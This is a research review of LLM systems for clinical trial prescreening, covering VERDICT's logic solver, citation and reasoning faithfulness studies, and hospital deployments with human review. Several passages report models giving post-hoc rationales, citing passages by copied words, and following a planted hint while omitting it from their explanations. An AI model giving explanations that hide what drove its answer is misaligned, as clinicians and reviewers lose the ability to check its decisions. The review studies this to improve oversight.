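First, an LLM breaks the trial's criteria into the smallest checkable conditions, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory limit, and records how "and", "or" and "not" connect them. It then reads the patient's record for those conditions only and marks each one as observed, imputed or unresolved, the three statuses described earlier. An invented patient illustrates the result.

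| Condition | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age between 18 and 80 | 64 | Observed | "64-year-old man" |
| Creatinine below 1.5 mg/dL | 1.9 | Observed | Laboratory report, 14 March |
| No organ transplant | No transplant | Imputed | Policy: assume absent if not mentioned |
| Able to attend weekly visits | Unknown | Unresolved | None |

Next, the solver tries to fill in the unresolved values so that all the criteria hold. If it can, the patient is eligible, and staff should confirm the values it assumed. Here it can't, because 1.9 is not less than 1.5 whatever the answer about weekly visits, so the patient is ineligible.

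A second solver then finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It keeps the trial's criteria fixed and drops as few of the patient's observed and imputed values as possible until the rest are consistent with the criteria. Dropping the creatinine value is enough, so it is the pivotal condition, the paper's term for a fact whose change would flip the decision. For an eligible patient, the solver instead looks for the smallest change that would violate a criterion. Finally, an LLM writes up the decision, evidence, assumptions and pivotal conditions for the clinician.

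The solver gives a change in age the same weight as a new blood test in this search, so the smallest change may be one that nobody can make. The list of assumptions can also include values that have no effect on the decision, for example when a criterion offers two alternatives and the patient already meets one.

VERDICT can declare a patient eligible while many items remain unchecked. One patient in the paper is a 65-year-old man with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. VERDICT confirmed his age, found nothing in the record to exclude him and declared him eligible, with 12 items left to check, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. That is reasonable for prescreening, as long as the coordinator sees the 12 items as clearly as the verdict.

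Translation into logic didn't reduce accuracy. On 552 patient-trial pairs from the SIGIR 2016 benchmark, VERDICT had an F1 of 0.900 with GPT-4.1, 0.836 with GPT-4o and 0.754 with GPT-4o mini. The best system without a solver scored 0.884, 0.806 and 0.691, so VERDICT's lead was small with the strongest model and larger with weaker ones. On 363 pairs from the TREC 2021 benchmark, VERDICT led by 0.04 to 0.10 with three other models. Another solver-based system did worse than LLMMatch there when both used GPT-5 mini, so adding a solver doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

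### Consistency about missing facts

Another patient in the paper is a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea. The trial excludes people who use recreational drugs and people who have recently taken sedating psychiatric medication. His record mentions neither, and the reasoning-first system gave that as its reason on both criteria, yet it labelled the first "not excluded" and the second "unknown". A reviewer who read either label alone would find it sensible, but together they show that the system did not handle missing information consistently.

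The researchers tested whether systems without a solver could follow such a rule. They wrote an explicit policy for missing information and gave the systems increasing amounts of help with it. The table shows how often each system reached the decision the policy required.

| Help given | LLMMatch, GPT-5 mini | LLMMatch, GPT-5 | Zero-shot, GPT-5 mini | Zero-shot, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and criteria only | 67.5% | 70.2% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
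| Policy included in the prompt | 64.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Verified facts for each condition added | 68.9% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| Policy already applied to each condition | 71.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 81.1% |

Putting the policy in the prompt made almost no difference, and LLMMatch did slightly worse with it. In the last row, the models only had to combine values that earlier steps had worked out, yet they departed from the required decision in 19% to 29% of cases. This is probably the most useful practical finding in the paper, because ordinary code can combine these values without error, and a developer can use it for this step without adopting the rest of VERDICT.

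A consistent policy can still be bad if it counts a criterion as failed whenever the record doesn't mention it, because it then rejects more patients with thin records. The paper notes that thin records are more common in some groups, depending on factors such as insurance status, language and continuity of care. It could not measure the effect because its patients were synthetic.

Missing facts also caused most of VERDICT's disagreements with the TREC labels. With GPT-5 mini, VERDICT disagreed with the labels on 59 of the 363 pairs, and the researchers traced the cause of each disagreement.

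| Main cause of the disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| VERDICT resolved missing evidence differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance more loosely than eligibility | 14 |
| An LLM translated text into logic incorrectly | 10 |
| VERDICT enforced a criterion that no patient record can settle | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

The benchmark doesn't specify how to treat missing evidence, so the 31 cases in the first row aren't clearly mistakes. If they all counted as correct, VERDICT's accuracy would rise from 84% to 92%. Accuracy could be very different from both figures at a hospital with a stricter or looser policy than the benchmark's.

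### What "by construction" covers

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes VERDICT's rationales as faithful by construction. This is a theorem for the formal version of a case. The pivotal conditions come from the same formulas as the decision, so changing them in the formulas flips the decision 100% of the time. But staff work with written records, which an LLM has to translate before the solver can start.

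When the researchers edited the written records and ran the whole system again, VERDICT changed its decision on 327 of 388 valid edits, or 84.3%. That is the highest rate in the study, but the clinician judged only 7 of the 15 VERDICT edits in the review valid, so the evidence is weaker than the number of edits suggests. Logical conditions may be harder to write into a record naturally, since incoherence was a common fault. The adjusted rate is 80.9%, and its interval (56% to 95%) overlaps with that of the reasoning-first system. VERDICT is probably more faithful from end to end, but this test doesn't prove it.

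TrialGPT's result shows that using a fixed rule to turn labels into a decision guarantees little on its own. The researchers' rule rejects a patient if any inclusion criterion is labelled "not included" or any exclusion criterion is labelled "excluded". The labels therefore determine the decision as strictly as VERDICT's formulas do, yet the flip rate was 61.1%. The failures to flip must come from how the LLM labelled the edited record or from how the test chose and carried out the edits.

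The researchers had another LLM audit the translation of trial criteria. It rated 1,088 of 1,092 individual conditions accurate, but only 328 of 348 complete criteria (94.3%), mostly because of mistakes with negation or with how conditions fit together. The 348 criteria came from 40 trials, so on average there was one faulty criterion for every two trials. At least four trials also had incomplete number ranges, such as "aged 18 to 65" turned into "at least 18", which the audit counted separately. The paper reports that such errors changed 2.8% of decisions, but this figure comes only from cases where VERDICT's answer differed from the benchmark, so it leaves out any faulty translation that happened to produce the expected answer. No similar audit covered the reading of patient records.

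The final write-up can also introduce errors. For the boy with sleep apnoea, VERDICT's rationale lists "stable medical history with no change in medications" as a criterion he meets. Three other systems reported that his record contains nothing about this, and the same rationale later lists medication changes among the things to confirm. The solver separates observed facts from imputed ones, but in this example the rationale the clinician reads does not.

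### Synthetic records and small samples

The patients in both benchmarks are fictional, and their descriptions are short, with a median of 70 words in one and 136 in the other. In the SIGIR benchmark, the eligibility label for each pair was decided by a vote among GPT-5's answers to five prompts. The prompts included the rationales of the systems being compared, which may have influenced the votes. A clinician checked 32 pairs, chosen to include many disputed ones, and at first disagreed with the voted label on 15. After reading GPT-5's arguments, the clinician judged ten of the 15 ambiguous, accepted the label on four and still disagreed on one.

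A clinician also compared rationales without knowing which system had written them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 of 16 pairs against the zero-shot matcher, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against LLMMatch, with two ties. The clinician reviewers were co-authors of the paper. In four of the pairs, the zero-shot matcher had the right label and VERDICT had the wrong one, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in three and called the fourth a tie. Four pairs are too few to establish much, but they illustrate that a preference for a rationale is not evidence that the decision is right.

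### Citations that follow a few copied words

Citations, like stated reasons, may not reflect what produced a model's answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages retrieved by a search. They call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also influenced it. A citation can therefore be correct even when the passage didn't influence the statement.

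To test whether a model chooses its citations by matching words, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again. If the model repeated the statement but now cited the doctored passage, it was probably matching words. This happened in 57% of cases when the search had returned the doctored passage as relevant, and in 12% when the passage was random.

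Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, stricter scoring and a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of its answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but only 3% did on a set based on web pages. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why the first found a much higher rate.

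Pasted text in patient records can cause the same problem, since a model that matches words may cite a copy with a misleading date. Nobody seems to have run the copied-words test on these records, so we don't know how often this happens.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained this way and found no improvement in citations over the model they were built from, with samples large enough to detect a change of about seven points. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found that medical agents trained this way kept the citation format, but 31.8% of their claims had no citation or one that didn't support them. *Position* (2026) suggests basing the reward instead on whether a model's answers change when the factors it called decisive change, which would amount to training on the flip test.

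Khan and Bhuyan advise anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs to also measure how often the output changes without the crucial edit. The VERDICT flip test has no such comparison. Irrelevant edits would have shown how many rejections turn into acceptances just because the text of the record changed.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces part of that activity during a run, to find the components that influence the model's citations. This method could show whether a citation depends on a passage's content or only on a matching name, but hospitals don't have the access to commercial models' internals that it requires.

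### Reasoning steps on medical questions

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning explains its answer only if the reasoning steps affect the answer. Several studies have tested for this effect on medical exam questions by removing information that the model had labeled as important.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

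A simpler explanation is that models are more often unsure when they are wrong, and an unsure model may change its answer after almost any edit. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a well-founded answer should survive the loss of one. The paper's own figures support this explanation. In a separate test, a paraphrase that kept all the clinical details changed the answer 10% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. For three of the six models, paraphrasing changed answers at least as often as removing a supposedly important concept did.

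Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, used 100 questions to run a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blanking out the information behind a reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that removing any single step changed fewer than 2% of answers to 486 medical questions. The objection about redundant clues applies to both results.

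Afolabi and colleagues' experiment with hints avoids that objection because we know what influenced the models' answers. The researchers added a line to the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. A patient record can contain similar hints, such as a referral letter that calls the patient "an ideal candidate for this trial".

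Results from other tasks are more favorable to written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) intervened in the internal activity of two small models as they worked through multi-step problems. In the larger model, 76.9% of the stated steps affected the answer in the way the text implied, compared with 54.8% in the smaller one. Editing the larger model's written steps instead gave 88.2%, so tests based only on outputs can overstate faithfulness as well as understate it.

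A criterion with a single limit is closer to these problems than to a diagnosis, because it depends on one fact that no other clue can replace. The results on exam questions therefore probably overstate the problem for simple eligibility criteria. They may be more relevant to criteria that need an overall judgement, such as whether a patient's heart disease is "clinically significant". *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning, and found no clinical study that measured it by examining a model's internals.

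### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

A cited reason can often help a reviewer even if it didn't drive the model's decision. In the creatinine example, the laboratory report of 14 March justifies "not met" even if the model was responding to the diagnosis of kidney disease. The coordinator can confirm the result in seconds, and one unmet inclusion criterion is enough to reject the patient. An acceptance needs more care because it is right only if every criterion is satisfied, including those for which the model has nothing to quote.

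A quote that supports an answer is weak evidence if the record contains an equally good quote for the opposite answer. This is usually not a problem when the record is a sorted table of dated blood tests. But for a criterion such as "stable symptoms", 200 notes probably contain passages that support either answer, so a reviewer can learn little from a quote about which answer is right.

Whether the stated reason drove the decision matters more when somebody acts on that reason. Suppose a coordinator tells a patient that a low platelet count kept them out of a trial, and the patient returns a month later with a normal count. If the count didn't drive the decision, the system may reject the patient again. By the adjusted figures, this would happen in about half of LLMMatch's rejections, if real changes in a patient's condition have the same effect as edits to a record.

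Whether the stated reason drives the decision also matters when a hospital reads rationales to find out how a system behaves. If the opinion in a referral letter affects the system's decisions but never appears in its rationales, reading more rationales won't reveal the problem. The hospital would have to remove the opinion from some records and compare the decisions. For numerical criteria, staff could change the cited value by hand in 50 rejected records and run the system again. This would show how often the decision flips, to within about 14 percentage points.

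## Studies on real patient records and in live use

Hospitals have tried several of these systems on their own patients' records, and one hospital group has compared assisted and manual prescreening in a randomised trial. The workflows mostly performed well, but the main results cover decisions, enrolment and review time, and do not include error rates for citations. Gupta and colleagues' audit of PRISM is still the main source of citation error rates for long hospital records.

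### The records and what reviewers saw

The largest collection of records comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a system called MSK-MATCH on 88,518 documents from 731 patients for six breast cancer trials. For every answer, the system retrieves relevant text and gives an explanation based on it.

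Callies and colleagues ran their pipeline on the records of 485 patients at 30 US research sites, for 36 trials. All four researchers are affiliated with Inato, which makes the tool. The average file was 28 pages long, and one in ten had at least 73 pages. The pipeline reads pages as images, because 46% of the pages in a sample contained tables, graphs, pictures or handwriting. That makes a quote harder to verify, since a program can't search an image for the quoted words until the image has been transcribed. In a sample output, the quote came with a file name but no page number, so a reviewer might have to look through the whole file to find it in context.

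Other studies used much shorter documents. Syed and colleagues gave their San Antonio system one progress note for each of 308 visits. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026), a French study known as PANCR-AI, used the summaries that doctors prepare for a tumor board, where specialists discuss a patient's treatment. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0 on notes that averaged from 22 to 987 words, depending on the clinic. A doctor who writes a summary has already sorted out much of the repetition and contradiction in the record, so these studies are an easier test than MSK-MATCH, which used 121 documents per patient.

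*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* describes a University of Kentucky system that its developers had tested only on 30 synthetic records. They planned an expert-reviewed test on real cases next. The system found an average of 950 candidate trials per patient. A reviewer could not read that many explanations and would depend on the system's overall labels to decide which ones to open.

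RECTIFIER screens patients for a heart failure trial, using clinical notes and other electronic record data. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that developed it, describes the randomised comparison in *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. The table compares the review arrangements in the studies that used real patients.

| Study | What reviewers saw | Who checked or set the answers |
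|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | For referred cases, a screening form already filled in with the AI's explanations | Human reviewers for the referred cases |
| Callies and colleagues | Each answer with a rationale and source quotes | One user per site, after seeing the AI's answer |
| Syed and colleagues | Nothing from the system | Two of three expert reviewers per patient, with the patients' own doctor settling disagreements |
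| Claessens and colleagues | Nothing from the system | Two oncologists working separately, with a third for disagreements |
| Fang and colleagues, 100 referral cases | Reasons for and against eligibility, and missing information | Three clinician reviews per decision, one of them assisted by the system |
| Mass General Brigham | Charts that RECTIFIER judged eligible | Study staff, in a short review |

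### Which decisions reach a person

MSK-MATCH decided 61.9% of cases by itself and referred the other 38.1% to people. The combined workflow was 98.6% accurate, with 98.4% sensitivity (the share of eligible patients it found) and 98.7% specificity (the share of ineligible patients it rejected). Rosenthal and colleagues report that this workflow matched or exceeded both people alone and the AI alone.

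Few errors got through without a person seeing them, though the 1.4% of decisions that were wrong could be in either group. If all the errors were in automatic decisions, 2.3% of those decisions were wrong, and if all were in referred cases, the reviewers got 3.7% of those cases wrong.

Referral doesn't always work this well. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes a system for a related task, classifying 1,597 possible medical events in a heart failure trial. The system alone agreed with expert reviewers in 83% of cases. When people took over the 16% of cases it was unsure about, agreement rose to 91%. If those people were always right, they corrected about 8 of the original 17 percentage points of disagreement, and more than half of the system's errors were in cases it was confident about and did not refer.

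Some workflows select cases for human review by the system's answer rather than its confidence. In the RECTIFIER trial, staff reviewed only the charts that the system had marked as eligible, so they could remove ineligible patients but could not recover eligible ones the system had rejected. In an earlier retrospective test that Aggarwal and Bhatt summarise, RECTIFIER's sensitivity was 92.3%, so it missed about one eligible patient in 13. Manual review missed slightly more, with a sensitivity of 90.1%. Reviewing only the charts marked eligible may be reasonable for prescreening, but staff then don't read the citations attached to wrong rejections.

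The Kentucky developers similarly plan to have reviewers concentrate on high-certainty matches and ambiguous cases. Kern's workflow emails the investigator about ambiguous patients, which avoids a separate queue for manual review. However, Kern tested it on synthetic cases whose labels followed the same protocol rules he used to build the system. The test therefore shows that the software applied its rules as intended, but not how often it would wrongly rate a decision as certain when using real records.

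### The randomised comparison of RECTIFIER

Mass General Brigham randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual prescreening for the COPILOT-HF trial over a set period. COPILOT-HF compares two ways of getting heart failure patients onto the recommended drugs, according to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*. The prescreening results appeared as a research letter in *JAMA* in February 2025 (HealthDay, *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, 2025). The eligibility rates in the table come from Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*.

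| Result | Assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients judged eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Patients enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Enrolled, as a share of those judged eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The staff who phoned eligible patients didn't know which method had selected each patient. About the same share of eligible patients enrolled in each group, so the extra patients found in the assisted group were no less likely to join. The advantage came from finding more eligible patients in the time available, perhaps partly because staff working by hand got through fewer charts.

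Few patients enrolled. If both methods enrolled patients at the same rate, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 19 would still occur about 4% of the time. Three of the researchers also hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

This is the best evidence that an LLM can speed up recruitment, because patients were randomly assigned to each method. It is much weaker evidence about rationales. Mass General Brigham describes a "short and rapid review" of the selected charts for outstanding issues, but doesn't say whether staff read RECTIFIER's explanations or went straight to the record. The retrospective test can't show whether rationales help either, because it compared only RECTIFIER's answers with those of study staff. Across 13 criteria, RECTIFIER's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100%, and staff accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 100%. The largest reported gap was for symptomatic heart failure, where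 RECTIFIER was right 97.9% of the time and staff 91.7%.

### Errors on real records

The San Antonio system classified 144 of 149 patients correctly, which Syed and colleagues report as 96.7% accuracy. But only 11 of the patients were eligible, so a program that rejected everybody would have scored 92.6%. Sensitivity is more informative. The system found nine of the 11 eligible patients, while the human screener described earlier found four.

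Those figures come from a subset of 55 patients whom the system had scored as moderate or strong matches. Selecting patients this way could have hidden the system's worst misses, but all 11 eligible patients were in the subset. A bigger problem is that there were only 11. Even if the system found every patient the screener found, an exact McNemar test gives p=0.06, and any other overlap gives a higher value. The gap between nine and four is large enough to take seriously, but another trial could easily produce a different gap.

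The system wrongly accepted three patients. Two had Lewy body disease, which it mistook for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. Both illnesses can cause dementia and hallucinations, so an accurate quote about either symptom could appear to support the wrong diagnosis. The third patient's heart disease had recently worsened, which the trial excluded for safety. Syed and colleagues attribute such errors partly to inconsistently worded criteria. The system also scores each visit separately, without accounting for how visits relate in time, which is a serious gap for criteria that depend on recent events.

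In PANCR-AI, Claessens and colleagues compared GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 7B with oncologists on 341 patient-trial pairs, from 85 patients and 12 trials. The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on criteria with more words or characters, and both associations held after adjustment for other features. A long criterion often combines several conditions, and a model that gets one of them wrong may get the whole criterion wrong. It is also harder to support with one quotation, which seemed to be a problem in the "Show Your Work" experiment. Splitting long criteria into single conditions would probably help with both problems, although PANCR-AI didn't test this. Callies and colleagues' prompt instead keeps nested conditions together.

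The models also did poorly on relevant past events and on recent conditions that had resolved. GPT-4.5 missed 29 of the 180 pairs that the oncologists judged eligible and wrongly accepted 13 of the other 161. The published table appears to have these two columns swapped, since the reported sensitivity of 83.9% fits only this reading. Missing information can't explain many of these errors, because the researchers removed criteria that the summaries never covered, such as blood tests and life expectancy, and told the models to assume that a patient qualified wherever the evidence was insufficient. A hospital couldn't fully do either, so its error rate might be higher.

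Sometimes the record itself is wrong. Aggarwal and Bhatt cite a survey of more than 22,000 patients with access to their electronic records, in which 21% reported an error in their notes. Of those, 42% considered the error serious, for example a mistake about a diagnosis or a medication. A model can quote such an entry exactly, and the quote can fully support the decision, so neither the model nor a reviewer who reads only the quote has any basis for flagging the error.

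### From single criteria to a whole patient

Accuracy on single criteria can overstate how well a system judges patients. Callies and colleagues report 87% accuracy on 7,021 patient-criterion pairs. Their 36 trials had 650 criteria, or about 18 each. If errors were independent, a system with 87% accuracy would get all 18 right for about 8% of patients (0.87¹⁸). At 98% accuracy, it would do so for about 70%. Real errors cluster in difficult records, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a reviewer usually has something to correct.

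*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* notes that strictly requiring patients to meet every criterion also excludes many who might qualify in practice, and that Gupta and colleagues got better matches by giving important criteria more weight. Callies and colleagues tried rules based on the number and the percentage of failed criteria, but left the final decision to the user because none of the rules gave an acceptable balance between missed patients and wrong matches.

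### When the correct answers depend on the system

Callies and colleagues' study is the closest to the situation this report covers, because users saw a rationale and source quotes for each answer and could then confirm or correct it. The study measured accuracy against the users' final answers, so a wrong answer that a user accepted without checking counted as right.

The pattern of corrections suggests that this happened. When the system said that a patient met an inclusion criterion, users almost never disagreed. The reported figures give about 700 such answers and a precision (the share counted as correct) that rounds to 1.00, which allows for three or four corrections at most. On the 2018 diabetes benchmark, where experts had set the labels in advance, the same pipeline's precision for "met" was 0.92. At that rate, more than 50 of the 700 answers would have been wrong. The two figures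 aren't directly comparable, because the criteria and records differed and the researchers inferred some labels from the user's overall decision about the patient. Still, it seems unlikely that the system became nearly perfect on messier records.

Users were much more sceptical of answers that ruled a patient out. More than 80% of the disagreements involved an inclusion criterion that the system marked as unmet or an exclusion criterion that it marked as met. Callies and colleagues think that coordinators were reluctant to exclude anyone without investigating further. If so, people checked the evidence when the answer would have lost them a patient, and accepted it when the answer let them keep the patient.

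Fang and colleagues' study had a partly similar problem. Two clinicians each judged 100 referred cancer patients against the same nine trials, with TrialGPT 2.0's help for half the patients and without it for the other half. The assisted and unassisted judgements, together with a third clinician review, determined the reference labels, so each method was compared with labels based partly on its own judgements. The table shows the results for the 900 patient-trial pairs. "Low fit" is the system's label for an unsuitable trial.

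| Method | Agreement with the reference | "Low fit" trials rated "highly recommended" | "Highly recommended" trials rated "low fit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians alone | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

Overall agreement was the same with and without assistance, but the serious errors differed. Assisted clinicians strongly recommended only one unsuitable trial, compared with 14 when they worked alone. They avoided at least seven of the eight such errors that TrialGPT 2.0 made, so they weren't simply copying its labels. However, they dismissed four suitable trials, up from two without assistance. This difference is too small to interpret, but it is worth watching because patients never hear about trials that clinicians dismiss.

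For four other groups of patients, clinicians rated only the trials that TrialGPT 2.0 had already strongly recommended. In 91% of these cases, they would also recommend at least one of the top ten. This doesn't show how many suitable trials the system missed. A synthetic benchmark in the same study gives some idea, because each patient description was written with one trial in mind. The top ten contained a recommended trial for 95% of those patients, but the intended trial for only 70%.

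### Shorter reviews

MSK-MATCH produced the largest time saving. Rosenthal and colleagues report that reviewers needed 43 seconds to screen a referred case when the form already contained the AI's explanations, compared with 20 minutes by hand. Each patient-trial pair cost $0.96 on average. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 180 words in 43 seconds. That is enough time to compare an explanation with a displayed passage, but far too little to search 121 documents for a later note that contradicts it. The reviewers must have relied on the system to find the right passages, and the high accuracy suggests that it usually did.

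Fang and colleagues recorded a smaller saving, from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient. With nine trials per patient, the shorter time is about six and a half seconds per decision. This excludes the time spent reading the patient's notes, which averaged only 325 words, so a clinician could remember the important facts. With a long record, a clinician could do little more in six seconds than read the conclusion.

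Users in the study by Callies and colleagues took longer, with a median of 5.5 minutes and a mean of about nine minutes per patient. The claimed 80% saving is a rough estimate because its baseline of 50 minutes comes from a 2012 study of manual prescreening in other trials. In San Antonio, Syed and colleagues compared about 20 minutes of manual review per patient with four hours of one-time setup for the AI. By that estimate, the system would start saving time after 12 patients, but this excludes the time staff would need to check its matches.

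### TrialGPT 2.0 in a tumor board

Between February and July 2026, a tumor board at the University of Illinois used TrialGPT 2.0 on 27 live cases. Clinicians searched for trials as usual while the system searched separately, and the board then reviewed both lists and chose which trials to recommend. Of the 54 trials the board recommended, 37 came only from TrialGPT 2.0, nine only from the clinicians and eight from both. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

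A second search by any method can only add trials, so having another clinician search might have produced part of this gain. The board had to go through the system's 339 suggestions to find the 45 it wanted. It judged only 12 of the others ineligible. The remaining 282 were trials the patient could probably join but that the board didn't favour, for instance because a standard treatment was better or the patient was too frail for intensive treatment. A cited rationale for each criterion would not have helped the board with these, since eligibility was not in dispute.

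In three cases, every trial the board chose came from the clinicians' list, and Fang and colleagues examined why TrialGPT 2.0 had missed them. In one case, the system ruled out a trial for people whose cancer had not yet been treated because the patient's record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians realised that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumor for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung tumor itself had effectively never been treated. A quote about the chemotherapy would have been valid and would have supported the rejection, and only someone who understood the rest of the history could see that it was misleading.

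In another case, the trial required that the patient's cancer had progressed on a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had received another treatment, so the system rejected the trial, but the board kept it as an option. The third patient was in poor health, with advanced dementia among other illnesses, so the system ranked the relevant trials low. It isn't clear that TrialGPT 2.0 was wrong about these two patients. The study didn't follow anyone through formal screening or enrolment, so the trials' staff may have turned them down on the same grounds.

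Clinical reviewers generally liked the system in a pilot survey with 104 ratings. They rated it 4.92 out of 5 for content safety, but only 3.92 for confidence in their decisions and 3.85 for efficiency. These ratings measure opinion, and a reviewer who missed an error would have no reason to mark the system down for it.

### Wider rollouts

Some hospitals have already moved to routine use. Memorial Sloan Kettering plans to introduce a platform from Triomics, the company behind PRISM, in two phases and eventually use it for all its trials. The platform gives an itemised rationale with source citations, which the center expects will let staff recruit faster and more confidently. At Mount Sinai, which uses PRISM, a research leader told MDLinx that the system lets clinicians concentrate on talking to patients instead of reviewing charts by hand. That aim is sensible, but it means fewer people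 will read the parts of the record that the system doesn't cite.

The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* describes another system, Synapsis AI, used in a phase III trial for polycythemia vera, a blood cancer. Synapsis AI listed about 30 eligible patients within seconds, and staff screened and enrolled more people than with standard methods. City of Hope, a US cancer center, has built its own HopeLLM into clinical work, according to Clinical Leader (2026). These accounts cover speed, enrollment and adoption. To learn whether staff catch the systems' mistakes, a hospital would need to record each correction and recheck a random sample of the uncorrected answers.

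### Why good results don't show that citations helped

MSK-MATCH combines an LLM with a curated set of trial information, a search of the record, a rule for referring cases, explanations and human reviewers. Any of these could account for its 98.6% accuracy. In the 61.9% of cases that it decided alone, no reviewer read an explanation before the decision, so the explanations could have helped only by making the model more accurate. The earlier comparisons give little reason to expect a large gain in model accuracy from explanations.

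The referred cases are more promising because reviewers used the explanations there. But the study compared a form the AI had filled in with a full manual search. A form with only the AI's answers might have saved nearly as much time and led reviewers to approve nearly the same decisions. It might also have led them to approve more wrong ones, which matters most for safety.

A follow-up study at Memorial Sloan Kettering was due to start in January 2026. Doctors alternate each month between the assisted workflow and usual care, and the study measures how many patients join a trial within 60 days. This should show whether the whole workflow increases enrolment, but it can't isolate the effect of the citations, because they are switched on and off with everything else. To do that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same AI answers, some of them wrong, with and without the supporting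 passages. Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* covers a randomised evaluation of human–AI teams by Parikh and colleagues, which comes closer to this because it studies how people perform with the AI's help.

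## Experiments with people screening patients

Jin and colleagues had two doctors screen patients with and without TrialGPT, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Emory University ran a larger randomised trial with study coordinators. Both experiments measured overall accuracy and how long screening took, but we can't tell from either measure how often people caught the model's mistakes.

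### What overall accuracy leaves out

A tool can help a reviewer get a decision right that they would have got wrong alone. It can also talk them out of a right answer. Overall accuracy measures only the difference between these effects:

change in accuracy = share of decisions wrong alone but right with the tool − share right alone but wrong with the tool

Suppose coordinators get 710 of 1,000 decisions right alone and 760 right with a tool, close to the result at Penn and Emory. The tool may have fixed 60 errors and caused 10, or fixed 150 and caused 100. Accuracy is the same either way, but the second case is much more worrying, especially if the new errors involve exclusion criteria that protect patients.

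To find out whether reviewers catch a model's errors, researchers have to look separately at the decisions the model got wrong. The correction rate is the share of these that the reviewer gets right. Researchers also need to compare this rate with that of people working without the tool, because the tool can cause errors even when the rate seems high. For example, if coordinators get 55% of these decisions right with the tool and 70% right without it, the tool has caused errors in 15% of them.

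Overall accuracy, correction of the model's errors, and new errors that reviewers make because of the model are therefore three separate outcomes. A citation should mainly help reviewers correct the model's errors, by giving them a reason to doubt a wrong answer.

### Two doctors with TrialGPT

Jin and colleagues paired each of six patient descriptions with each of six cancer trials, for a total of 36 pairs. A physician on the team based the descriptions on real patients and changed the identifying details. Two doctors judged every pair, answering "No" if the patient was definitely ineligible or "Maybe" if the trial's staff should investigate further. One doctor saw TrialGPT's predictions and the other didn't, and each had the predictions for half the pairs. Neither doctor saw the same pair twice, so memory of an earlier answer couldn't affect the result.

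Accuracy was 97.2% with TrialGPT and 91.7% without it. These percentages fit 35 and 33 correct answers out of 36, a difference of two answers. The article reports that this difference isn't statistically significant. An exact McNemar test would give p=0.5 even if the two conditions differed on only those two pairs. A study would need roughly 270 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

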